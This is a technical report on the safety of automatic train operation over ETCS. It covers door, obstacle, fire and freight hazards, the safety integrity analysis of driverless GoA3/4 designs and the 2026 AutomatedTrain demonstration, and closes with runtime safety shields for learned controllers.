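| Doors open off the platform or on the wrong side | The ATO requests opening in the wrong place | Supplies platform data at most | Separate door release, driver |
| Departure with someone trapped | A door locks on a coat or strap | Nothing | Driver's check, passenger alarm |
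| Movement during boarding | The brakes release or hold too weakly | Can stop a backward roll, but allows forward movement within the authority | Holding brake, door-traction interlock, driver |
| Fire | Equipment overheats, or someone starts a fire | Nothing | Fire detection, passenger alarm, driver, evacuation rules |
| Excessive forces in a freight train | The ATO brakes or pulls too abruptly | Nothing while speed and distance are within limits | Limits in the locomotive, driver |

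ATO's "non-safety" label therefore depends on both ETCS and all the barriers in the last column. Most of these barriers are older than ATO, because trains with human drivers need them too.

ERA's ATO specification assigns these tasks either through exported constraints or only in notes. Under one exported constraint, the driver's door commands always override the ATO's. One note makes the driver responsible for checking that it is safe to start automatic driving, and another refers to EU vehicle law for the release of the doors. The notes exclude these tasks from the ATO but don't ensure that anyone performs them well.

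### Obstacles and level crossings

Track detection equipment finds trains but does not normally detect a fallen tree or a person. The ERTMS Users Group makes it optional to connect the ATO to obstacle detection systems at GoA2, because the driver is there to look out and brake.

At main-line speeds, this is weak protection. Suppose a driver sees a car 300 metres ahead, takes 2 seconds to start braking and then slows the train at 1 m/s². From 160 km/h, the train hits the car at about 142 km/h. The driver could stop in time only from about 81 km/h or less. The same limits apply when a person drives, so railways rely heavily on fences and crossing barriers to keep the track clear.

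ERA's documents are inconsistent on whether the driver must still watch the track. Under its specification, a driver stays in the cab at GoA2 partly to check that the track ahead is clear. But its driver's handbook lists only three responsibilities in AD mode: skipping stops when required, correcting the train's position after an inaccurate stop, and operating the doors when prompted on the display. The handbook also requires a check for obstacles before departure. A train operator that adopts automatic driving should state in its rules that the driver must also watch the track between stations.

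The trackside sends ETCS the protection status of each level crossing. The ATO keeps driving if the crossing is protected. Otherwise, for example when the barriers have failed, the ATO disengages as soon as the crossing appears on the display, and the driver drives the train over it. The segment profile can also require a stop before an unprotected crossing, and the ATO includes that stop in its journey time.

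This handover is more abrupt than the one after an ordinary loss of operating conditions. ETCS leaves AD mode, and under ERA's specification the ATO then has no five-second transition and no brake command. The driver has to take control promptly, while ETCS continues to enforce its own limits. A car can still be trapped between the closed barriers of a protected crossing, and the last safeguard is then again the driver's view of the line.

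### When the ATO stops short and requests door opening

The EU's rolling stock law, published in consolidated form by EUR-Lex (2025), calls the control of passenger doors "a function essential to safety". Under this law, releasing a door allows it to open when a passenger presses a button or the train sends a central opening command. Until it is released, the door must stay closed and locked, even if its controls lose power.

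The ATO may request that the doors open but does not release them. ERA's specification assigns the release to "a safe system" outside the ATO. Under the rolling stock law, either the train crew or an automatic device linked to the platform stop controls the release, separately for each side of the train.

For example, a 200-metre commuter train is due to stop at a platform barely longer than itself. The segment profile allows a stopping error of 2 metres, but the train stops 12 metres short, leaving its rearmost door beyond the end of the platform, above the ballast.

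If the ATO has measured the position correctly, it doesn't request opening. Four conditions must hold before it may do so:

- The train's configuration allows automatic door opening.
- The ATO is engaged.
- The train is at a standstill.
- The ATO expects the train to stop within the permitted window.

If the train stops short, the last condition fails. The display shows that the train has stopped short, and the ATO applies the holding brake and disengages. The driver gets the signaller's authorisation, informs the passengers and moves the train forward manually. At defined locations, the ERTMS Users Group wants the ATO to move the train forward itself, with the doors locked. Its published scenarios allow for both methods.

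Suppose the ATO's position is wrong by those 12 metres. The ATO gets its distance measurements from ETCS, which has a standard allowance for error of 5 metres plus 5 per cent of the distance travelled since the last balise. That allowance reaches 12 metres after only 140 metres. The ATO calculates that the train is where it should be, so all four conditions appear to hold and it requests door opening. ETCS does not intervene, because the train is standing still within its movement authority.

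At this point, safety depends on the door release. If nobody has released the doors, the ATO's request has no effect. If the driver is responsible for releasing them, he or she has to notice that the train is in the wrong place. The display doesn't reveal the error, because it uses the same wrong position and so reports an accurate stop. The driver needs an independent reference, such as a stop marker on the platform or a camera view of the rear doors.

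An automatic release device can fail in the same way. ETCS can supply it with platform data, but if it also relies on the ETCS distance measurement, it makes the same 12-metre error as the ATO. A balise close to the stopping point would reduce the error allowance to about 5 metres, still more than the 2 metres permitted here. A sensor that physically detects the platform beside each door would be a more independent check.

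If the doors do open, the driver can close them again, because the driver's door commands take priority. But a passenger at the rear door may already have stepped out.

The door-traction interlock keeps the driver from moving the train forward by blocking traction power until all doors are closed and locked. This protects passengers still in the doorways, but not someone who has already fallen.

A wrong request from the ATO to open the doors is harmless only if the door release does not depend on the same wrong information. ERA's specification gives no method for ensuring this. The rolling stock law requires a demonstration that the risk is acceptable. According to that law, one door open in the wrong place could directly kill or severely injure one person, and several could kill or severely injure more than one on trains where passengers normally stand near the doors.

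#### Doors on the wrong side

If the journey profile gives the wrong side for the doors, the ATO requests opening on that side, but the doors there stay shut as long as the safe system has released only the platform side.

With manual opening, the display shows the driver which side to open, based on the same journey profile. A driver who follows it without looking out would repeat the error. The railway can therefore count the driver as a separate barrier only if the driver checks the platform before touching the door controls.

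### Closing the doors and departing

Before departure, the ATO counts down the remaining time at the platform. If the train is configured for it and ETCS is in AD mode, the ATO sends the command to close the doors when only the time needed to close them is left. The countdown doesn't account for passengers who are still boarding. ERA's specification places obstructed doors outside the ATO's scope.

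The doors themselves are the next barrier. Under the rolling stock law, a door that closes on an obstacle must stop and then either reopen or remain free to move for a limited time. The law also limits the force on the obstacle. The driver can also override the ATO's door commands.

Until all doors are closed and locked, the ATO can't start and the interlock separately blocks traction. But a coat sleeve or bag strap may be too thin for a door to detect, in which case the door locks with the material caught in it. The interlock still permits departure because it checks only that the doors are locked and can't detect the people beside them. At GoA2, the driver's check before pressing the button is meant to catch this.

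If the driver misses it, someone inside can still use the passenger alarm. While the train is stopped at a platform or departing from one, the alarm must brake it directly to a complete stop, and the driver can't cancel the braking before then. Legally, departure lasts from the moment the doors lock until the train has partly left the platform.

After that, the driver has about 10 seconds to acknowledge the alarm before the brakes apply automatically. A train at 60 km/h covers 167 metres in that time. The alarm also depends on a passenger noticing what has happened, since a person trapped outside can't reach it.

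#### When the interlock fails

The door-traction interlock can itself be defective. The US Federal Transit Administration's *Safety Advisory 22 1 Rail Car Passenger Door Inspection and Function Testing* (2022) describes a train that could run without its doors fully closed because a short-circuited wire kept the interlock circuit energised, which overrode the interlock. The open-door indication did not show that a door was open. The operator's maintenance checks missed the fault, and the operator discovered it only after an incident.

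The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reports in *The train could be moved with the carriage doors open* that the interlock on a Melbourne train was designed to switch itself off after a period of time, which allowed the train to depart with open doors. The bureau recommended that the operator, Metro Trains Melbourne, consider modifying the override system, and later accepted the operator's proposed actions.

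Neither case involved ATO over ETCS, but both are relevant to it. The ATO also will not start the train unless the doors are closed and locked. If it gets this information from the same circuit as the interlock, one false signal satisfies both checks. The American fault also left the staff without a warning, so several seemingly separate barriers failed together. When a safety analysis counts barriers, it should consider which faults could defeat each one, because several checks of the same circuit may amount to a single barrier.

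The rolling stock law also allows the driver to override the interlock in exceptional situations, such as moving a train with a faulty door. An operating rule then has to replace the technical protection, for example by requiring staff to guard the door.

### Keeping the train still

The train must stay still while passengers board. The ATO requests the holding brake when the train stops and adds the ordinary train brake if the holding brake is too weak. Most trains are expected to confirm that the holding brake is on. If a train can't, the ATO assumes the brake is on once it has sent the command, so a brake that failed to respond could go unnoticed.

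The door-traction interlock does not stop a train from rolling down a slope with its doors open, because it blocks only the motors. On a gradient of 10 per thousand, with the brakes off and no rolling resistance, a train accelerates at about 0.1 m/s². It rolls more than a metre in the first 5 seconds, enough to move a doorway away from someone stepping through it.

Speed measurement may not detect the movement quickly either. For door control, the rolling stock law treats a train as being at a standstill at 3 km/h or less. The rolling train in the example would take about 8 seconds to exceed that speed and would travel about 3.5 metres in that time. Until then, equipment that relies on this threshold alone would still allow the doors to open.

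ETCS's functions against unwanted movement protect the railway from a runaway train more than they protect passengers in the doorways. Its standstill supervision applies in Stand By mode, before a journey begins. During a station stop, ETCS can brake a train that rolls against the selected direction of travel. But if the train has a movement authority and creeps forwards, ETCS permits the movement, so the brakes and the driver have to prevent it.

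### Fire and track conditions

ETCS does not detect fires on board. The ERTMS Users Group requires the ATO to connect to fire and smoke detection only at GoA3 and GoA4. At GoA2, the driver receives the alarm and decides what to do.

Passengers may be safer at the next station than stopped in a tunnel, so the rolling stock law lets the driver override the braking that a passenger alarm starts, as long as the train is away from a platform. The ATO can't make this decision, because it uses its tunnel data only to calculate speeds.

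The ETCS trackside can announce track conditions, such as places where trains should not stop and sections of line without electric power. ERA's specification gives the ATO no function for carrying out the actions these conditions require and leaves them to ETCS, other systems or the driver. On the approach to a powerless section, for example, the ATO uses its own track data to avoid requesting traction, but the driver or another system has to switch off the main power or lower the pantograph, the arm that collects current from the overhead line.

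### Forces inside a freight train

Rough driving can endanger a freight train without breaking any limit that ETCS enforces, as the Swiss trial showed. If the locomotive brakes much harder than the wagons, the wagons push against it. If the locomotive pulls while wagons at the rear are still braking, the couplings stretch.

ERA's specification includes braking rules meant to give the software a driver's skill. On a train with wagons, the ATO should not use the locomotive's separate brake until the train has stopped, except at stops where staff need slack couplings. The ATO may use the electric brake alone only above a speed set for that train. Some bridges or curves may need lower braking forces, and the segment profile can mark these areas. The locomotive can also enforce force limits, but only if it has the necessary data.

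On steep descents, bad driving can weaken the brakes that ETCS relies on. Wagons store compressed air for braking and need time to refill their reservoirs after each application. An ATO that repeatedly applied and released the brakes could leave too little air for a full emergency stop. ETCS would then command the brake at the right moment, but the train would slow less quickly than ETCS had assumed.

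According to ERA's specification, the ATO may need to adapt its braking on steep slopes to prevent this. The other protections are the design of the air brake and a driver who notices the pressure falling. If neither is reliable enough, the ATO's choice of braking pattern directly affects safety, and ETCS can't compensate for a poor choice.

### What this asks of the driver

The driver is a barrier against nearly every danger in the table, but has less to do while the ATO is driving. Monitoring automation is itself demanding, because the driver must stay attentive through long periods when nothing goes wrong and then react within seconds.

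Trains have a device that checks whether the driver is responsive. ERA's specification assigns this check to a system outside the ATO. The device can stop the train if the driver falls ill or falls asleep, but a driver can respond to it without looking at the track, the platform or the doors.

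## Can the driving software stay non-safety-rated when the driver leaves?

The driving software can keep its Basic Integrity rating without a driver only if other equipment takes over every task the driver did to keep its errors harmless. Foreste and colleagues examined whether the planned European design for GoA3 and GoA4 meets this condition, and could not conclude that it does. By their figures, seven of the driving software's fourteen functions need a safety integrity level, and one of them, opening the doors, needs SIL 4.

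### Three modules in place of a driver

The design splits the on-board ATO into modules. The **driving module**, which reuses the core functions of the GoA2 software, runs the train to its timetable, stops it at platforms and requests door opening. The **processing module** replaces the driver and the attendant when something goes wrong. It monitors doors, fire alarms, passenger alarms and equipment failures, selects the train's response, and can sound the horn. The **repository** fetches journey profiles, track data and train data from the trackside, shares them with the other modules and reports incidents to the trackside. A separate perception system monitors the track and the surroundings.

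The designers accept that the processing module has to be safety-rated, but they want the driving module to be Basic Integrity at every grade of automation so that it stays compatible with GoA2. This is safe only if the rest of the train can catch every dangerous error the driving module makes.

### From severity to a safety level

Foreste and colleagues took each output of each function and asked what would happen if it came when it should not, failed to come, came too early or too late, or was wrong. They traced each failure from the function to the module, then to the train and the railway, and finally to a possible accident. The severity of that accident set an initial tolerable failure rate:

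| Severity | Consequence | Initial rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many people affected, several deaths | 10⁻⁹ |
| Critical | Very few people affected, at least one death | 10⁻⁷ |
| Marginal | Injuries but no deaths | 10⁻⁶ |
| Insignificant | Possible minor injury | 10⁻⁵ |

The top two rates come from the EU's common safety method, and the analysts added the other two.

If an established standard fully controls a hazard, the hazard needs no further analysis. The ETCS specifications do this for overspeed and for running past the movement authority. For most other hazards, the analysts looked for safety barriers outside the three modules and raised the tolerable rate according to how much each barrier reduced the risk. These barriers include technical ones, such as the door-traction interlock, and human ones, such as an attendant who checks that a train is empty before it goes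 to the depot. The analysts also allowed for physical conditions that limit the risk. A missing holding brake, for example, is dangerous only on a slope.

The risk reduction credited to a technical barrier depends on how often the barrier fails and how often staff test it. If it fails unnoticed at a rate of λ per hour and staff test it every T hours, a common approximation is that it is unavailable for a fraction λT/2 of the time. A barrier with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is unavailable about 0.01 per cent of the time if staff test it daily, which reduces the risk by a factor of about 8,000. If they test it once a year, it is unavailable more than 4 per cent of the time and reduces the risk by a factor of only 23.

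The method also allows comparison with a similar system already in service. The analysts found that driverless metros, the obvious candidate, operate in conditions too different from those of a main line. They drew ideas from metro safety requirements but did not count them as evidence of safety.

### What the driving module needs

The table shows the final rates for the driving module. The class in the last column follows from the SIL bands.

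| Function | Final tolerable rate per hour | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Start door opening | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| Regulate traction and braking | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Request the holding brake | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Determine the module's own state, such as engaged | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Check departure conditions | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Compute operational speed and acceleration | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Keep to the timetable and save energy | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
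| Manage low adhesion | 10⁻⁵ | Basic Integrity |
| Supervise service brake efficiency | 10⁻⁵ | Basic Integrity |
| Control initial traction | Above 10⁻⁴ | Basic Integrity |
| Stop exactly at the intended location | Above 10⁻⁴ | Basic Integrity |
| Acquire train data | Above 10⁻⁴ | Basic Integrity |
| Determine maximum authorised speed | No impact | No requirement |
| Detect the final stopping point | No impact | No requirement |

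These rates are requirements, not measurements, and they assume the barriers that the analysts credited.

The two functions that plan the train's speed need SIL 1, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that ETCS would catch any overspeed they caused. One possible reason is that the emergency braking itself could injure standing passengers, since 10⁻⁶ is the starting rate for accidents that injure but don't kill.

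Accurate stopping is puzzling in the opposite way. It has one of the loosest requirements in the table, but the only barrier listed for it is a proposed check that the train is alongside the platform. Either the analysts assumed this check would exist, or they assigned the danger of a misplaced stop to the door function. If they assumed the check, Basic Integrity is enough for accurate stopping only if somebody builds it.

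### Why a speed error is harmless and a door error is not

If the driving module calculates too high a maximum authorised speed, ETCS brakes the train, and if the figure is too low, the train is late. ETCS does not use the module's figure, so an error in it cannot weaken the protection. The function therefore needs no safety rating, even though speeding can kill many people.

No equally strong safeguard protects against a wrong request to open the doors. The speed threshold for door release and the door-traction interlock guard against open doors on a moving train, but neither checks whether there is a platform outside.

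If a driverless train stops at a signal on a viaduct, a software fault could make the driving module request door opening. The speed threshold would permit this because the train is at a standstill. At GoA2, a driver could withhold the release or close the doors again, but without one, passengers could step out before anyone noticed. The final rate for door opening is 10⁻⁹, the same as the starting rate for a catastrophic accident, so the existing barriers did not make the requirement any less strict.

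A new barrier would have to reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000 to bring door opening down to Basic Integrity. By the approximation above, a platform check that staff test daily could fail up to about 8 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. If they test it once a year, the limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, in the SIL 3 band.

Foreste and colleagues propose that the ATP system check the train's alignment with the platform, keep doors beyond the platform closed and have passengers told to use another carriage. This would catch a faulty request from the driving module but might miss a wrong position, because the ATO and ETCS would share the error. The analysis assumes that the barriers are fully independent of the ATO modules, so the platform check would need its own source of position to count fully as a barrier.

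### Excess traction, from hazard to final rate

For example, the function that regulates traction and braking outputs a traction request. An excessive request could derail a passenger train, so the initial rate for this failure is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Several barriers then reduce the risk, depending on what the extra traction does:

| Effect of the wrong request | Existing barriers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
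| The train goes too fast | ETCS | Nothing, if the ETCS data are correct |
| The train moves off with its doors open | Door-traction interlock | Failure of the interlock |
| The train moves while it should be held | Holding brake, roll-away protection | Movement the brake cannot prevent |
| Forces inside the train become too high | No confirmed barrier | Separation or derailment, especially of freight trains |

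The final rate is 10⁻⁷, so the barriers against the catastrophic outcomes contributed a factor of at least 100. The individual factors are in a separate spreadsheet. Reaching Basic Integrity, which starts at 10⁻⁵, would require another factor of 100.

The analysts looked for that factor in the last row. They proposed to the designers that the vehicle's control computer limit traction according to the train's weight and load. The designers answered that only trains with ATP would get the new ATO, and that ATP can cut traction. They added that the ATO can receive information about the freight and adapt its driving accordingly.

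Neither answer satisfied the safety team. ATP can cut traction, but some system must first detect that there is too much, and the designers had not named one. Better information about the freight helps the ATO drive well, but it is not a safety barrier, because it has no effect once the ATO has failed.

The safety team then pointed to a solution from an earlier European project, X2Rail-4. On curves and at points where a train derails most easily, the control computer would limit how much harder the rear locomotives may push than the front ones pull. UNISIG and the ERTMS Users Group were to study the idea before anyone formally requested a change to the specifications.

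### Three ways to keep the rating

Foreste and colleagues see three ways to keep the driving module at Basic Integrity, which designers can combine.

**Documenting existing barriers** is the easiest remedy, because a train may have protection that nobody has recorded in the specification. For automatic coupling, for example, the designers had not confirmed whether the vehicle has an interlock that prevents it from starting too early. But documentation helps only if the barrier exists, and somebody still has to show that it works without a driver, because existing barriers were designed for manually driven trains.

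**New barriers could be added**, such as traction monitoring in the vehicle's control computer or the platform check. Each becomes an exported constraint on vehicle builders or ETCS suppliers, who have to develop, test and maintain it for as long as the driving module depends on it.

**The processing module could supervise dangerous outputs.** The driving module would still request traction or door opening, but the safety-rated processing module would check each request before it took effect. The processing module needs a high rating anyway. Its final rate is 10⁻⁹ for emulating the driver's actions, monitoring the state of the train's systems, and deciding which of two coupled units is in charge.

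For this check to reject a door request on a viaduct, the processing module has to know where the train and the platforms are. It would get its track data from the repository, which needs a rate of 10⁻⁹ for acquiring segment profiles and for matching them to the route. An error in the ATO's copy of the track data mostly makes a train late or triggers ETCS braking at GoA2, but at GoA4 the same kind of data would help decide whether the doors may open.

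All three remedies move the safety work away from the driving module but don't reduce the total much. The supplier could still revise the driving software cheaply, as long as the checks did not depend on how the software made its decisions.

X2Rail-4 identified hazards in the driving functions in version 0.3.0 of the specification. Its safety experts gave a list of hazards to the designers but had little further contact with them, and some of the gaps were still there in version 1.0.0. In *ATO GoA3/4 Specifications review documentation*, Bruzzo, Freda Albanese and colleagues (2024) also found that the interaction with ATP, door management and the exported constraints needed better definition.

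The specification has since reached at least version 1.2.0. Foreste and colleagues list that version's requirements against each hazard, but their rates are based on version 1.0.0. Under a newer version, the driving software can stay non-safety-rated only if a new analysis takes the changes into account and finds that Basic Integrity is enough for the driving functions.

### When stopping is dangerous

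The remedies work best for errors that a supervisor can correct by refusing a command or applying the brakes. They work less well for a fire on board, because the train may have to keep running until it reaches a station or another place where people can get out safely.

European standards already require passenger trains to be able to run for some time with a fire on board, but this ability doesn't help if the driving module stops commanding traction in a tunnel. The safety analysts therefore asked whether the driving module should become safety-relevant, or whether the processing module should take over the traction commands when it detects a fire. They left the question open. Blocking the driving module's output would not help, because the danger is a missing traction command.

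Fire also shows how much a low rating can depend on other measures. The processing module's fire-alarm function needs only Basic Integrity, at 10⁻⁵ per hour. The analysis lists fifteen barriers for it, from fire-resistant materials to rescue planning, but six are only proposals. The proposed barriers include automatic travel to a safe stopping place, a way for passengers to trigger the same response, and coordination of the evacuation to keep people away from smoke and live wires.

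The passenger alarm raises a similar difficulty. With no driver to acknowledge it, the alarm could go to a control centre, but the radio connection might fail. Automatic braking could then stop a burning train in a tunnel. The designers replied that the processing module could report the alarm or react to it automatically, which identifies the module responsible but leaves open what it should do. The safety team asked whether the rolling stock law could be amended.

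A driver who sounds the horn can hear whether it works. Without a driver, even the horn needs a separate check. The analysis assumes either a daily test or a signal from the vehicle when the horn is defective, with a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour. A microphone on the train could also check the horn.

### What the analysis leaves out

Foreste and colleagues worked from the bottom up, asking how each function in the specification could fail. This method finds the dangers that a listed function can cause, but it can miss those that arise from operations as a whole, such as passengers leaving a stranded train by themselves. Another group in the same project was responsible for a top-down analysis, which starts from the operations. Coupling and emergency procedures were still too vague for a complete assessment.

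The study covers only GoA3 and GoA4, so its rates do not apply to GoA2, where a driver provides many of the missing barriers. It also excludes sabotage and cyberattacks. Its barrier calculations treat failures as independent, but an attacker could disable a barrier first and then trigger the error it was meant to catch.

The study also excluded perception, although the analysts note that it is hard to separate from the processing module. Perception detects an obstacle and the processing module decides what to do, so a safety requirement has to cover both. The analysts' list of final rates has no entry for the function that defines reflexive reactions to incidents, which a train would need if something appeared close ahead.

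### Detecting obstacles without a driver

A train without a driver needs a system that can detect obstacles at least as far away as the train's stopping distance. The table assumes emergency braking at 1 m/s² on level track and one second between when an obstacle appears and when braking starts.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 73 m |
| 80 km/h | 269 m |
| 120 km/h | 589 m |
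| 160 km/h | 1,032 m |

No sensor can detect an obstacle round a curve or behind a hill, so a train that had to be able to stop short of every obstacle would often have to run slowly. Main-line trains with drivers do not meet this standard either. A railway has to decide whether a driverless train should detect obstacles as well as a human driver does or better, and that choice determines how reliable the sensors must be.

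The ATO is not allowed to drive in On Sight mode at GoA2. The analysis for GoA3 and GoA4 assumes that it is allowed to, so perception would also have to take over the driver's task of stopping short of another train.

#### Confining machine learning to perception

Recognising a person or a fallen tree in a camera image usually takes a trained neural network, and the European railway signalling standards were not written for such software. Engineers can limit the problem by using machine learning only to interpret the sensor data. Conventional software developed to SIL 4 then decides whether to brake.

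In such a design, perception reports an obstacle and its distance to a protection computer, which follows fixed rules. If the obstacle is far away, the computer slows the train with the service brake, since an animal may leave the track in time. If the obstacle stays, the computer stops the train. If the obstacle is too close for the service brake, the computer applies the emergency brake. The protection computer handles obstacles much as ETCS handles the end of a movement authority, and the driving software can stay at a lower rating for this hazard because it does not control whether the train brakes. Similar perception systems can also watch passengers at the doors, read lineside signals and refine the train's position.

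The neural network still has to be reliable, because the fixed rules cannot respond to an obstacle it has missed. Two separate channels can help, for example one using cameras and the other radar. If either channel reports an obstacle, the system assumes there is one. If the channels disagree for too long, the system reports a failure, and the train slows, stops or switches to remote or manual control.

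Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 100. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 times. But if a tenth of the misses have a common cause, such as heavy snow or an object that neither network encountered in training, the combined figure is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or about one in 900. The common causes almost entirely determine the result, so adding a third channel with the same weakness would hardly improve it. Engineers have to show that the channels recognise obstacles for different reasons, which is harder than showing that each one usually works.

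Treating every report as real also increases false alarms. These are less dangerous than missed obstacles, but a sudden stop can injure standing passengers, and repeated stops could make the train unusable.

For the learned part, engineers could use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products written mainly for road vehicles. It requires a structured argument that the system is safe in all the conditions it will operate in, including evidence that the training data are varied enough. The prospects are best for metros and freight trains. By 2022, obstacle detection experiments had only covered speeds up to about 120 km/h, so the necessary evidence was lacking for high-speed trains.

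One of the driver's tasks cannot be specified. An experienced driver notices an unusual noise, smell or vibration and suspects a fault. Sensors can measure sound and temperature, but it is unclear how well they would have to perform to replace that experience, so it is also unclear what a certifier should test.

### What AutomatedTrain demonstrated in 2026

The German project AutomatedTrain put several of these ideas on a converted Mireo regional train. The partners, who include Deutsche Bahn, presented it in Berlin-Spandau on 8 September 2026, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). Siemens Mobility says the German government had announced about €42.6 million in funding.

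After receiving a start command, the train prepared itself, ran self-tests and travelled without a driver from the depot to its starting station. Siemens Mobility adds that the train detected and reacted to obstacles on the way. The project also demonstrated automatic stabling, in which the train parks itself after service.

*Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* (Claij, 2026) describes a safety system called Advanced Vital Vehicle Operation, which connects the technologies on board. It controls the train's preparation, direction of travel and braking functions, monitors its movement, and brings it to a safe state after a fault. Its role resembles that of the processing module in the European design, since both make safety decisions alongside the ATO. It also raises the same question about fires, because stopping a burning train is not enough to make it safe.

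Euronews' *Neues Projekt von Siemens* (2026) calls the run the first fully automated one in an open rail system. Claij points to an earlier example from 2023, when the train builder CAF and the Dutch operator NS had a train without passengers drive itself a few kilometres from a yard to Groningen station.

Depot runs are a sensible place to start. Trains usually move slowly there, so the system needs to detect obstacles only a short distance ahead, and an empty train has no passengers who could fall from a wrongly opened door. For the same reasons, the demonstration tested neither the function with the strictest requirement in the European analysis nor obstacle detection at main-line speeds.

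A successful demonstration also cannot establish a low failure rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 independent and representative encounters without a miss. Some of those encounters could come from trains that still have drivers. Siemens Mobility and its partners in another German project plan to test obstacle detection on the Berlin S-Bahn in daily operation, with vehicle testing and validation scheduled for 2028. The AutomatedTrain partners have drawn up common technical requirements and an architecture as a basis for standardisation and approval.

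## How do runtime safety shields for learned controllers work?

A learned controller is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. In reinforcement learning, a common training method for control tasks, the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts itself to increase that reward. The result is often a neural network that nobody can check line by line.

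A shield lets engineers use a learned controller without proving anything about it. At each step the controller proposes an action, and the shield checks whether the system could still be kept safe afterwards. It allows the action if so and replaces it otherwise.

Engineers could penalise dangerous actions during training instead of using a shield. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) calls this a soft guarantee, because the controller may still choose a heavily penalised action while it explores or when conditions differ from those in training. The study's shield blocks any action it predicts would overload a power line.

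### Safe states and the way out of them

The safe set contains every state that breaks no rule. For a train approaching a stopping point, a state is a position and a speed, and every position short of that point is in the safe set at any speed. But a shield can't allow every action that leads to a safe state, because a train travelling at 160 km/h ten metres before its stopping point has broken no rule yet but can't brake in time.

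Shields therefore use a smaller set, called an invariant set. From every state in it, at least one available action keeps the system in the set under any disturbance the model allows. Because this holds at every step, the system can stay safe indefinitely. The train's protection envelope is such a set.

The shield also needs a fallback controller to supply such an action, in this case full braking, when the shield rejects a proposal.

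Permissiveness describes how much freedom a shield leaves the controller. A shield that always brakes is safe but useless because it leaves none. A maximally permissive shield blocks an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest possible invariant set. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a shield intervenes only when it has to. The paper replaces a blocked action with the closest allowed one, which may not be best in the long run. Choosing the best replacement is still an open problem.

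### Simplex: a verified controller in reserve

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s, so that engineers could try out complex control software without risking the equipment. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple controller that somebody has, and a switch between them. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. The complex controller may stay in charge only while

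every state that the system could reach before the next check lies in R.

Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. Engineers now often call this runtime assurance, although *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that research communities use these terms differently.

The simple controller limits what the whole system can do. If it can recover from only a few states, the switch must keep the complex controller within those states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports an extreme case with a simulated hopping robot. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned controller never controlled the robot, which still stayed safe and earned the maximum reward for staying healthy.

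*Learning When to Act* (2026) found a similar result with a simulated pendulum. Its controller normally learns both what command to give and how long to wait before the next one. When the researchers fixed the waiting time, the shield took over on 80.6 per cent of steps. A perfect safety record can therefore come almost entirely from the shield, so a study should also report how often it intervened.

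According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most shields of this kind intervene only when the controller is about to take an unsafe action, and the fallback may then be safe but inefficient.

### Shields computed from a safety rule

An algorithm can also compute the shield from a model of the system and a formally stated rule. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues published this idea, called shield synthesis, in 2015, and Alshiekh and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning in 2018.

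The algorithm starts with all the safe states. It removes every state in which no action is certain to lead to one of the remaining states, and repeats this until nothing changes. What remains is the largest invariant set, W. The shield allows an action only if

every state that could follow the action lies in W.

One pass is not enough to remove every state that makes an overrun unavoidable. In a simplified example, a train moves a whole number of squares per step and can change its speed by one square per step. At a speed of 3 with 2 squares left, it can slow to 2 and land exactly on the last square. It then has a speed of 2 and no squares left, so it will overrun even if it slows to 1. The algorithm removes the speed-2 state in its first pass and the speed-3 state in its second.

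A train's position and speed vary continuously, so the algorithm has to divide them into a grid. A finer grid wrongly excludes fewer safe states but takes longer to compute, and each quantity added to the model multiplies the number of cells.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that automates much of this work. The software calculates the risk of every action in every state and hides the actions whose risk is too high. In one test, a simulated agent had to cross slippery ground near lava, with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The shielded agent still broke the safety rule a few times, as expected with thresholds above zero. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training.

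Where no reliable model exists, the invariant set can be built from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a method that starts with a small set and tries to enlarge it as the controller gathers experience. A larger set replaces the current one only if it passes a certification test on data that were not used to produce it.

Some systems called shields don't guarantee a safety limit. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) describes one for traffic lights that balances improving traffic flow against overruling the controller as little as possible. It updates its traffic model from observations and regularly recomputes the best compromise. This can reduce congestion, but it doesn't guarantee that a queue will stay below a given length.

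### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, measures how far the system is from the edge of an invariant set. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. In its simplest form, the defining condition is that in every state of the set, some available command satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. It can't fall faster than h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero, so the system never leaves the set.

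For a train, h can be the distance to the stopping point minus the braking distance, d − v²/2b. If u is the commanded acceleration, with negative values for braking, the condition becomes

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

The table applies this to a train at 160 km/h with b at 0.7 m/s² and α at 0.05 per second.

| Spare distance beyond the braking distance | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.09 m/s² |
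| 500 m | −0.31 m/s² |
| 100 m | −0.62 m/s² |
| 0 m | −0.70 m/s² |

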